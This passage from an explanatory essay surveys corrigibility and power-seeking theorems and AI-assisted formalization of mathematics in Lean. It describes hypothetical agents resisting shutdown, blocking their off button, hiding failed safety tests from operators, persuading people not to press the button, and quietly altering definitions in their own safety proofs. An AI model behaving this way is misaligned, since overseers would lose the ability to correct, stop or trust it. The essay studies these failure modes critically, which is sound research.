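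The 2016 paper had already shown that human error can end deference. Neth's more original point is about how the theorem is explained. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the robot's reasoning as "exactly analogous" to a well-known theorem that free information never makes an expected utility maximizer expect to do worse. But a robot that defers also gives up the option of ignoring the answer. If ε is 2 per cent, hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is still worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Obeying her answer is worth slightly less. The theorem about information therefore justifies listening to Alice but not obeying her. The analogy seemed sound because the human in the original game is never wrong, so listening and obeying are worth the same.

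Neth also argues that the game brings back the problem it was meant to solve. Designers wanted a robot that would defer even if they couldn't specify human preferences correctly. But if signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about those preferences, and those beliefs may be just as hard to specify. A robot that was confident about a plan to stop climate change might go ahead without asking, even if the plan permanently turned the sky orange.

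Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry before the game existed. They imagined an AI told to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are unhappy. It might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates a later version of the objection, from MIRI, with an AI that is sure it should fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and unsure only which colour that is.

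The theorem is correct, and researchers learned from it that a machine can have a reason to accept correction without any special reward for shutting down. But it is not a guarantee about real machines. Neth writes that Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, took the result to be an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". Neth thinks this ambition faces a dilemma, because strong assumptions may not hold for real AI systems, and little can be proved from weak ones. The game is still a good way to study when a machine has reason to accept correction, since changing one of its assumptions produced the formula 8 − 10e.

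### What the power-seeking theorems proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; best-known version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied how common the incentive to avoid shutdown is. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model with a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

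They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they imagine many possible reward functions R and average how well an agent could do under each of them from a given state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s, and γ sets how much the agent values future reward. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

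The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues count these by taking a reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose a very patient agent can end up in a kitchen, a bedroom or a shutdown state, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so avoiding it is optimal in the other four. If there were 99 places to stay instead of two, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 99 per cent of the orders. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of other outcomes by not dying immediately, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

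This isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is usually a detour. The formal work therefore distinguished gaining power from doing what is best for most goals, which people tend to conflate. It also showed that an agent can avoid shutdown without having a human-like survival instinct.

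### From the theorem to trained systems

Turner and colleagues cautioned that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, not a random one. More boldly, they also wrote that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and they conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

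Readers could easily remember the bolder claims in this work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) correctly notes that the theorem covers most reward functions, not all. Yet it concludes that power-seeking "is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences", because researchers have proved or measured it in the settings where they currently can. Those settings include optimal policies and small grid worlds. A forecast about superintelligence is still a hypothesis, however solid the grid-world results are.

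Richard Ngo had challenged the focus on optimal policies in an online discussion with Turner. He argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power. He thought such a policy was more like a cheat sheet than a skill. He also argued that a neural network trained on a random reward might get stuck long before it learned to pursue goals, and that any goals it did learn could differ from the reward used to train it.

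Turner replied that physicists often start with a simplified model and then ask which differences between the model and reality matter. We can also rule out some actions without predicting exactly what a clever agent will do. Turner didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but was sure that Kasparov wouldn't allow checkmate in two moves.

Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made the work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents that plan using an internal utility function, but not about optimal policies for a reward function. So Turner had come to reject the inference from optimal policies to trained systems, which Ngo had criticized from the start. Shimi warned about the same mistake in research on goal-directedness.

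Trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, as *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) acknowledges. Its more general theorem covers any decision process that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its utility function. If more of the outcomes involve staying on than shutting down, most settings lead to staying on. The theorem doesn't assume optimality, but it still counts possible settings and doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce.

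In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) moved further from the original forecast and found insufficient evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without prompts towards large-scale tasks. Experiments and incident reports can now help test that claim. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the AI agents got their goal from another AI agent. This is more relevant to Turner's claim than a count of reward functions, though it doesn't show that the agents sought power for its own sake.

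### Counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but denies that they support the usual argument for an AI catastrophe. That argument has to show that many AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that they would find power useful. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the technical sense, an agent also gains power when it becomes better able to save whales or help people.

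He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose that in the kitchen-and-bedroom example, Dreamland contains 98 states in which the agent counts different sheep. One or another of these states has the highest reward in 98 per cent of the orders, so going to Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. If this reasoning holds, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI systems harmless. But we should stop drawing conclusions from the number of states if we think a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike.

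This seems to me the most damaging objection to using the theorem as a forecast.

The percentages depend on how someone divided the world into states, which the theorem doesn't specify. This dependence doesn't affect the proof, or the more modest point that shutdown closes off options an agent might want.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If it values shutdown most, it will shut down, even if most other arrangements of its rewards would lead it to avoid shutdown. A defender could reply that training is imprecise, so an agent designed to accept shutdown could easily have ended up with different values. The proportion of arrangements that lead to avoiding shutdown would then be relevant if training errors scattered rewards among states roughly at random, but the theorems give no reason to think they do.

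Other philosophers have been more sympathetic. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction, though it is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad reports that Dmitri Gallow also found a tendency to preserve options, but Gallow argues that disempowering humans might remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

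### Against proxy optimization

Neth's later paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a theorem about a more general worry, the problem behind Goodhart's law, that an AI system will do harm by optimizing a proxy. It starts from a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the true value of the world depends on several features, but the proxy leaves some of them out. Because resources are limited, optimizing the proxy as far as possible drives every omitted feature to its minimum.

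Suppose we care about happiness x and beauty y, and value their sum. Resources allow any combination for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximizes only happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition, called compactness, under which they said optimizing a proxy is guaranteed to go too far eventually. Roughly, it means that nobody can keep trading one feature for another without running out of resources or falling below a given level of value. Neth shows that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example with happiness and beauty even when the AI improves the world. The theorem guarantees harm only if the omitted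 feature can fall far enough, and in the example beauty can't fall below zero. The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a lowest possible score. We could rescale the total of happiness and beauty to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which outcomes are better, and the AI would do just as much damage.

Neth suggests a replacement condition called actual balance. It requires that the world has more than the minimum of some feature the proxy omits, and that every outcome with the minimum of that feature is worse than the present. Optimizing the proxy far enough then makes things worse than they are now. The proof is short because the condition contains most of the conclusion. That is an advantage here, since anyone applying the result can see what they have to establish about the world.

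Neth calls the model itself "only a proxy" for the phenomenon, because it leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour and applies only in the long run. One remedy in the paper is to optimize a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. Stopping an AI system means switching it off, so the remedy works only if the system allows it.

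## How does AI turn an idea into checked mathematics, and where does the meaning get lost?

The disputes about shutdown and power-seeking were mostly about what the theorems meant for real machines, and less often about whether the proofs were right. AI systems can now do much of the work of getting proofs right by writing them in a form that software checks line by line, even when the original proof runs to thousands of pages. But the software doesn't check whether the theorem means what people wanted it to mean.

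### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of a proof against axioms, rules of logic and earlier results. The user writes a statement and a proof in a formal language, and can type "sorry" in place of any missing part. When nothing is missing, Lean's kernel, the core checking program, accepts or rejects the proof without using AI.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) explains why mathematicians want checked proofs. If an AI model gets each step of an argument right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a 1,000-step argument has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being entirely correct (0.99^1000). A much better model that wrote 100 papers a day, only one of them wrong, would still be hard to use, because someone would have to read all 100 to find the wrong one. Kontorovich would rather have ten papers a year with checked proofs,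 provided he could read the formal statements well enough to know that they meant what he wanted.

That condition is necessary because Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the formal definitions and the axioms. Even this guarantee depends on which parts of the software the proof relies on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version gave the whole text. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

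The fake proof used a shortcut that trusts compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists that shortcut as an extra axiom whenever someone prints the axioms behind a theorem. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Users can guard against such problems by reading the list of axioms and running the proof through a second, independently written kernel. Neither precaution helps if the statement being proved is not the intended one.

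### From a sentence to a checked theorem

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a language such as Lean. A person or an AI system has to choose the definitions, state the theorem, prove it, and check that the statement means what people intended.

The choice of definitions can decide whether a sentence is true. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) gives the example "the integral of sin x / x from 1 to infinity exists". On one definition, this means that the area between 1 and R approaches a fixed value as R grows. The sentence is then true, because the curve alternates above and below the axis and the areas largely cancel. Lebesgue's definition also requires the total area to be finite when every part is counted as positive. That total is infinite, so the sentence is false. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, can express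 both versions, so the translator has to know which one the author meant.

A translation can also go wrong in stating the theorem. Suppose a competition problem is to find all whole numbers with some property. A translator might write "there is a set S that contains exactly the numbers with this property". This can be proved in one line, without finding the numbers, by letting S be the set of numbers with the property. Kontorovich describes how AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, avoids this. A language model suggests about 100 specific answers, such as {1, 2, 4}, and AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each one. It quickly disproves about 98 and concentrates on the rest.

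To prove a theorem, an AI system can break the informal argument into small claims, mark each one "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), and then replace the placeholders with proofs one at a time. The resulting proof may be ugly. Kontorovich shows a proof of about 140 lines that the square root of 2 is irrational, although Mathlib already contained the theorem. In another test, AlphaProof proved a fact about the Riemann zeta function in a way that even experts could barely follow. Kontorovich didn't mind, because he already knew that the statement was the one he needed.

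Checking the meaning is the hardest part to automate, because the file contains the statement but not the intention behind it. Ma recommends a checklist that includes the type of each object, the order of "for all" and "there exists", and edge cases such as zero and the empty set. The last item is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and see whether it reads like the original.

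### One statement or a whole theory

Most research on autoformalization has dealt with single statements whose definitions already exist in a library. The problems on Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization are similar, since people can state them mostly with Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of additions. The position paper *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) argues that this focus leaves out most of the work.

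Min and colleagues use Euclidean geometry as their example. The bottom level consists of basic notions that only axioms describe, such as "point" and "on the same side of a line". Definitions such as "angle" and "triangle" are built from these, and notation and helpful lemmas come next. Pythagoras' theorem is at the top, because stating and proving it requires everything below it. In April 2026 the best method correctly translated 71.4 per cent of statements at the top level, but people had already built the lower levels. Min and colleagues knew of no method that attempted to build those.

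A mistake in a lower level can spread to everything above it without causing an error message. Suppose the definition of a triangle accidentally allows three points on one line. A proof that every triangle has a positive area will fail, so somebody will probably notice. If the definition instead leaves out obtuse triangles, proofs about all triangles will still work, because there are fewer triangles to cover. Definitions that are too narrow are therefore harder to catch than definitions that are too broad.

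### Fermat in 11 days

AI systems soon began to build the lower levels too. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked version. Dozens of agents running the company's AI model Claude had written its roughly 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days in August.

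The agents' first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which, so that many agents can work at once. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents defined many things that Mathlib lacked, and usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had argued about but not computed.

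The finished proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel also accepted it. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem is exactly the one in a short reference file, and Anthropic derived Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from it. These checks protect the result from mistakes in the agents' definitions because the final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. If the agents had misdefined "modular curve", one of the many advanced concepts in the proof, the argument might have failed, but any argument that passed the checks would still have proved Fermat's theorem.

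In October 2026 the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

More people have to trust the definitions here, because the final statement includes the list of groups. If one family on the list were defined too broadly, the theorem would be easier to prove and less informative. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, June 2019) had already presented a version of the statement in Lean, using an axiom to leave out the proofs. People could therefore examine what the theorem meant years before a computer could check its proof.

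*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) also reports a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and describes the different route the project took. The theorem itself is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Everyone agreed on what the theorem meant, so the fault was clearly in the proof.

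By November AI had formalized an entire reference work. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes a library of about 16 million lines, based on an algebraic geometry text of about 7,500 pages. The position paper's account of what AI could do was thus out of date within seven months. The library also makes more definitions matter, since other people will import them into their own proofs. Permanent tags link each part of the library to the passage it came from, to help with checking.

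An alignment researcher who formalizes "goal" has no such passage to link to. Mathematicians had agreed for decades on what a simple group is, and they already believed the theorems. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, put the odds that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9 per cent. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes him as writing that the new version "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". If the agents had "disproved" Fermat, everybody would have looked for a mistake in the translation into formal mathematics. When two formal definitions of "goal" disagree about whether a thermostat has one, nobody knows which definition is wrong.

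Patrick Shafto, who manages a programme on AI and mathematics at the US defence research agency DARPA, sees a similar problem in behavioural science. In his slides, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, he writes that it is "not totally clear what to formalize, given the limited state of theory". He also thinks the potential gains are greatest in that field.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

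Sometimes the translation changes a convention. Klowden and Tao (2026) point out in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that people often state Fermat's Last Theorem for "natural numbers", assuming these start at 1. In Lean they start at 0. If an AI system translated the theorem without excluding zero, it could disprove the resulting statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

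A translation can also add an assumption. Someone who wants a theorem about all continuous functions might get one about all differentiable functions, which is easier to prove but leaves out functions with sharp corners. The Fermat project deliberately proved several famous theorems only in the special cases its argument needed, and its documentation warns people not to cite them as the general theorems. These restrictions do no harm to Fermat's theorem, but they could mislead anyone who searched the files for a theorem by name.

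In other cases, a theorem is *vacuously* true, meaning that nothing meets its conditions. For example, "Every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because there are no such primes. The problem is obvious here, but it could be missed in a long theorem whose ten conditions each look reasonable yet can never all hold at once.

Finally, a definition can match the wording of an idea but not its meaning. Consider a function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for everything else. It jumps at 0, so it has no slope there. But Lean's `deriv`, which looks like the ordinary derivative, must return a value at every point, so by convention it returns 0 where no derivative exists. As Ma explains, Lean can therefore prove that `deriv` of this function at 0 equals 0. A reader would naturally take this to mean the graph is flat there. Mathlib has a separate expression, `HasDerivAt`,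 for asserting that the derivative exists.

### How often do statements go wrong, and what catches them?

People make these mistakes too. Min and colleagues report that researchers found 118 errors in the 371 human-written formal statements of ProofNet, a widely used benchmark (31.8 per cent). In PutnamBench, a collection of 672 competition problems in Lean, people have found at least 58 errors (8.6 per cent). Researchers use these statements as answer keys when they test AI systems.

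Ma reproduces results from an earlier paper that tested automatic checks on 200 AI-written formal statements. Experts had labelled each one as right or wrong. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Check | Right statements accepted (of 70) | Wrong statements accepted (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean can compile it | 70 | 130 |
| Majority vote by a language model | 60 | 25 |
| Lean can reduce it to the reference answer by unfolding definitions | 8 | 0 |
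| BEq | 51 | 0 |

All 200 statements compiled, although nearly two thirds were wrong, so compiling is weak evidence that a statement is correct. This result doesn't show how often today's models make mistakes. The language model caught most of the errors but missed 25.

The last method, BEq, tries to turn the AI's statement into a human-written reference statement, and the reference back into the AI's statement, using a limited set of transformations. The limit is needed because a checker that could use any theorem could show that "1 + 1 = 2" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, since both are true.

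Ma concludes that two statements are equivalent whenever BEq accepts them. Min and colleagues disagree, because BEq has a language model write the proof of equivalence and restricts the techniques it may use but not the background facts. The table includes only 51 acceptances, too few to settle this, since an error rate of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed. When a stricter successor, BEq+, accepts a statement, it is right 98.0 per cent of the time, but it accepts only 48.3 per cent of the correct statements. It can still accept n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n as equivalent, because it can easily prove both.

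Min and colleagues also doubt that there is a single right standard for judging a translation. Suppose the reference statement is that the integral of 2x³ ln(x² + 1) from 0 to 1 is positive. Everybody would accept a translation that writes 1 + x² instead of x² + 1. But the integral equals 1/4, so "1/4 > 0" is also equivalent, and most people would reject that as a translation. Where to draw the line depends on how much calculation we are willing to ignore when we compare two statements.

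For alignment, a bigger problem is that BEq and BEq+ need a correct reference statement, which exists for Fermat's Last Theorem but not for "the AI lets people switch it off".

### A button that nobody can press

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to formalize the sentence "If someone presses the button, the agent halts." This is only one of the conditions in the research on corrigibility, and it looks like the easiest. In simplified Lean, the assistant might write:

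```
def Obeys (A : Agent) : Prop :=
  ∀ h ∈ histories A, ∀ t, pressed h t → off h (t + 1)
```

Here `histories A` contains everything that could happen when agent A is running. The definition requires that in every such history h and at every time t, if someone presses the button at t, the agent is off one step later.

Now consider an agent that bolts a steel plate over the button before anyone can reach it. No history contains a press, so the proof is short:

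```
theorem plate_obeys : Obeys plateAgent := by
  intro h hh t hp
  exact absurd hp (never_pressed h hh t)
```

The theorem is vacuously true. Its proof begins by supposing that somebody presses the button, then uses the fact that nobody can in the next line.

The English sentence left out something people took for granted, that the button should keep working. The formal definition is faithful to that sentence, so a reviewer who translated it back would find nothing wrong. A different automatic check could catch the omission. If we asked the AI to prove that at least one history contains a press, it would instead find a proof that none does.

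One repair is to consider attempts to press the button, and to choose them independently of the agent:

```
def Obeys₂ (A : Agent) : Prop :=
  ∀ s : Schedule, ∀ t, tries s t → off (run A s) (t + 1)
```

A schedule s lists the times at which people try to press the button, and `run A s` is what happens if they follow it. The agent has to pass for every schedule. The agent with the steel plate now fails, because some schedules include an attempt at noon, when it would stay on. The new condition can't be vacuous, because some schedules contain attempts.

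But people don't follow a fixed schedule. They decide to press the button when they see something worrying, and an agent can influence what they see. An agent that shuts down at once whenever anyone presses the button, but hides its failed safety tests so that nobody ever wants to press it, satisfies `Obeys₂`. The proof would be valid and the condition would not be empty, but the model treats people's decisions as if the agent couldn't affect them.

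We could let the attempts depend on what the agent tells people. But then a sufficiently persuasive agent could talk people out of every attempt, and the condition would be vacuous again. To rule this out, we would need to distinguish honest reassurance from manipulation, and no textbook defines that distinction for an AI system to translate.

### Reading only the statement

Even so, both gaps in the button example were visible without reading a proof. This is the main argument that formal statements help people oversee AI. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people can't keep up if they have to read everything a model writes, but that they can divide the work with Lean, which checks the long proof while a person checks the statement, definitions and assumptions. Miranda admits that this is not trivial, and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no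 proof.

Formalizing the button sentence also made its assumptions easier to find. In English, it is hard to see where "If someone tries to press the button, the agent halts" assumes that the agent can't influence people. In `Obeys₂`, a reader can point to `Schedule` and ask why the agent has no effect on it.

How much work this saves depends on the length of the definitions. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short, and so are the definitions it relies on. `Obeys₂` is also short, but a realistic version of `run` would have to describe the agent's software, the computers it uses and the people around it. Checking only the statement might then mean reading thousands of lines. Klowden and Tao also mention the risk that someone could subtly alter important definitions in a shared library. An AI system could do the same if it wrote the definitions for its own safety proof.

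AI can help people understand formal statements as well as prove them. Shafto suggests deriving consequences from a formal statement and comparing them with the consequences people expect. In the button example, someone could ask an AI system to find an agent that satisfies `Obeys₂` and still deceives its operators. The operators would quickly see that they didn't want that agent, even if none of them could read Lean.

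## Does cheap mathematics speed up clarity or error in alignment theory?

Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, spent two months of 2026 on what he calls "vibe research". The name comes from vibe coding, where people describe the program they want and let an AI write most of the code. He described the project in *What comes with cheap math?* while it was unfinished. He and Anson Berns wanted to know when people can justifiably trust an AI, and they modelled both the people and the AI as logical inductors.

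### When should one reasoner trust another?

Standard probability theory assumes that people know everything that follows from what they believe. On that assumption, anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic already knows the trillionth digit of pi. Real reasoners have to work such things out, and need a way to make sensible guesses in the meantime. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from MIRI, presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time.

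*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction with a stock market. Each statement is a stock whose shares pay $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent will buy or sell its shares for 50 cents. Very roughly, the reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with limited computing power and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits by trading with it.

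For example, as far as anyone can tell, about one in ten of the digits of pi is a 7. Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for digits it hasn't had time to calculate. Each time, a trader can sell it a share for 20 cents and pay out $1 if the digit is a 7. That happens about one time in ten, so she makes 10 cents per share on average. After 1,000 digits she has made about $100, and she can keep going indefinitely. A logical inductor therefore has to move its price towards 10 cents.

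Demski uses logical inductors to represent human scientific and philosophical progress as well as the improvement of AI systems. He translated results from the paper *Deference Done Better*, about when one person should defer to another, into this setting, which gave him an abstract criterion for trustworthiness. He and Berns then examined specific proposals for making an AI trustworthy, with Demski concentrating on positive results and Berns on negative ones.

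One of the model's obvious gaps is that the definition of a logical inductor restricts only its long-run behaviour. A market that gave away $1 a day for a million days and priced everything well after that would still qualify, because the traders' profits would stop at $1 million. A theorem that people should *eventually* trust an AI therefore doesn't show that they should trust it this year.

Demski lists other gaps himself, including that the model ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose an AI predicts that a bank will fail, the customers hear this and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The prediction was accurate, but the AI caused the failure. The model also covers only what people should ask an AI to do, not whether training would produce an AI that does it. Lean would accept the proofs despite these omissions. But since Demski published the list and hasn't asked anyone to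 rely on the results, he has formalized the idea early without committing to it prematurely.

### What the AI did and what it left for Demski

Demski mostly used Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and sometimes asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a second opinion. He and Berns talked once a week and exchanged their full AI chats as well as AI-written summaries. The full chats were useful because each could ask an AI for a new summary of whatever interested him most.

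He told Claude to verify everything in Lean, but he had not read the Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements. He read the proofs in ordinary mathematical English, as he would read a paper, and asked the AI whether the Lean versions matched the English ones. Several times this uncovered big gaps between the claims and what Lean had verified, and he expected there were more.

Lean lets people skip reading a long proof if they read the statement carefully, but Demski had so far read neither. His experience shows that questioning the AI is worthwhile, but he doesn't report how many gaps he found and couldn't know how many he missed.

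Demski eventually slowed down and spent a couple of weeks trying to understand all the results himself. He calls the backlog "intellectual debt", after technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. He had to judge whether the Lean code matched the written explanations, whether the explanations matched his intuitions, and whether his intuitions matched reality. His brother told him that "digging out of AI knowledge holes is a huge undertaking". Demski was writing the results out in his own words and thought even a rough draft would take at least another couple of weeks. In the meantime, he released the chats and summaries, warning that they probably contained some AI slop.

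He was not confident that AI had made the work faster. Working with Claude shifted his attention from the mathematics to intuitions, so he found it hard to guess how long he would have needed alone. But he felt that Claude had passed a tipping point, where he could "just keep going and keep making progress". Both impressions could be right if he got results faster but came to understand them at about the same speed as before.

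This evidence is very thin, since it comes from one researcher's account of one unfinished project, with no similar project done by hand for comparison. Only a few months earlier, others in the field had a different experience. In a March 2026 forum discussion, a researcher whose colleague tried to hand work to language models about once a day reported that the models were mostly good for finding known facts. They could occasionally combine such facts to finish a dense proof, but were almost always useless for anything new. The models improved between the two reports, but the researchers also worked on different problems in different ways. Demski expected that Fable, a newer model, would have done better than the one he used, so his doubt about speed may already be out of date.

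### What 500 hours would buy

Faster mathematics may not produce understanding much faster. Suppose a researcher has 500 hours, and that building a model by hand takes 40 hours and checking whether it fits takes 10. Suppose also that AI cuts the building time to one hour.

| Method | Hours to build | Hours to check | Result of 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 | 10 | 10 checked models |
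| With AI | 1 | 10 | about 45 checked models |
| With AI, without checking | 1 | 0 | 500 unchecked models |

Building has become 40 times faster, but the researcher gets only four and a half times as many checked models. Even if building took no time, she could check only 50. The gain shrinks if AI-written models take longer to check, as Demski's weeks of digging suggest they might. If each took 49 hours to check, she would be back to ten models.

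AI-made models may also be worse, because someone who spends 40 hours building a model does a lot of thinking along the way. Suppose one in five handmade models fits well but only one in twenty AI-made models does. The researcher would find two good models by hand and about two with AI. The 500 unchecked models would include 25 good ones, but she would have no way to tell them from the other 475.

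She could do better by spending one more hour per model having the AI look for counterexamples before she checks anything herself. If this eliminates four out of five models, in 500 hours she can build and test 125 models and check the 25 that survive. If the AI never rejects a good model, about six of those 25 will be good. This seems to me the best argument for using AI to produce mathematics faster, but it depends on whether the AI can find the failures that matter. In alignment theory, people often don't know what those failures are until someone points them out.

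### Easier ways to fool yourself

Demski thinks AI makes it much easier to fool yourself with mathematics. When an economist published an impressive model, it used to be some evidence of careful, if imperfect, thought. Now people can produce such a model without thinking much.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all authors have thought their idea through, and that before AI assistants, 60 per cent of these careful authors and 10 per cent of the careless ones produced an impressive model. A reader who saw an impressive model could be about 86 per cent confident that its author had been careful. If AI raises the two rates to 95 and 80 per cent, the reader's confidence should fall to about 54 per cent.

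However, careful work on a mathematical model was never very good evidence that the model fit its subject. Turner and colleagues worked carefully on their power-seeking theorems for years, and Turner still came to regret the focus on optimal policies. But the effort such work took did limit how many impressive models a reader had to deal with.

AI also makes it easy to add assumptions until a proof works. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to prove that people should trust a certain AI system. The proof fails, so the assistant adds the assumption that people can always recognize a good argument. It fails again, so the assistant adds the assumption that the person and the system mean the same thing by every word. Each assumption sounds reasonable. But if a theorem has ten of them, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding in practice, the chance that all ten hold is only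 about 35 per cent. In Lean, these assumptions are part of the theorem's statement, but people will only notice them if they read it.

Trying many definitions carries a similar risk. Suppose a badly fitting definition has a 5 per cent chance of giving the theorem a researcher hopes for. If she tries 50 such definitions, and their chances are independent, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will give the theorem. A reader who sees only that one will be much more impressed than they should be. When each definition took a month, a researcher could hardly have tried so many.

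The choice of questions could also suffer. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out of a conference of about 60 mathematicians and other scholars, warns that people may come to prioritize questions because of "their amenability to automated mathematics". It attributes this risk to the growing involvement of technology companies and to university budgets and hiring. The declaration does not measure the effect, but something similar has happened before without AI. Economists preferred Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus labour to Rosenstein-Rodan's big push partly because they knew how to model it.

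Alignment theory may be especially exposed to this. Ripoll (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Autonomization of Mathematics*, suggests that AI is well suited to exploring structures people have already formalized, but may struggle most to extract the right structures from the world. The essay is philosophical and doesn't test AI systems, but if it is right, an AI would help more with proving a hundred theorems about logical inductors than with deciding whether a scientist resembles one. A researcher who wants visible progress would then have a reason to choose the theorems, all of which would depend on the definition of a logical inductor.

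### Models that are easier to throw away

Lock-in often happens because changing a definition would take too much work. AI could reduce that work in Lean by trying to repair, overnight, the proofs that the change breaks. A researcher with a hundred theorems about trust would have less reason to keep a bad definition of trust. But readers who learned the old definition would still have to learn the new one, and people would still have to revise the prose arguments that rely on the old one.

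Researchers could also check much more often whether a conclusion still holds under a different definition. Repeating an argument with five rival definitions could once take most of a year, so hardly anyone would have done it. If it takes an afternoon, researchers have little excuse not to do it. They should report all five results, so that readers don't see only the definition that worked.

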